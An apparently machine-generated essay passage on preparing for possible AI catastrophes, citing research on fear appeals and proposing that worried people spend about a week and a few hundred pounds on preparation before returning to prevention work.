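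Some anxiety can be useful if it leads to action. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2015) combined studies of more than 27,000 people and found that frightening messages changed behaviour more when they included steps people could take. However, *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war* found that arousing fear increased activism among women and decreased it among men, and that people's intentions to act depended directly on denial and on how much power they felt over political events. A leaflet about AI emergencies would therefore do better to list a few practical steps than to describe how everyone might die.

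### A week and a few hundred pounds

One compromise for people who worry about AI is to spend about a week and a few hundred pounds on preparing, then return to preventing disaster. A week is about 2 percent of a working year, so even a full-time safety researcher would lose little research time. The limit also stops preparation from becoming an ongoing pastime.

The same limit would make no sense for a government, which needs more than a week to train hospital staff to work without computers. It also doesn't suit work on laws against disempowerment, because that work is already prevention.

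Most people don't work on preventing AI catastrophe, so spending a week preparing for one takes almost no effort away from prevention. They could contribute to prevention by using an hour of that week to write to a legislator.
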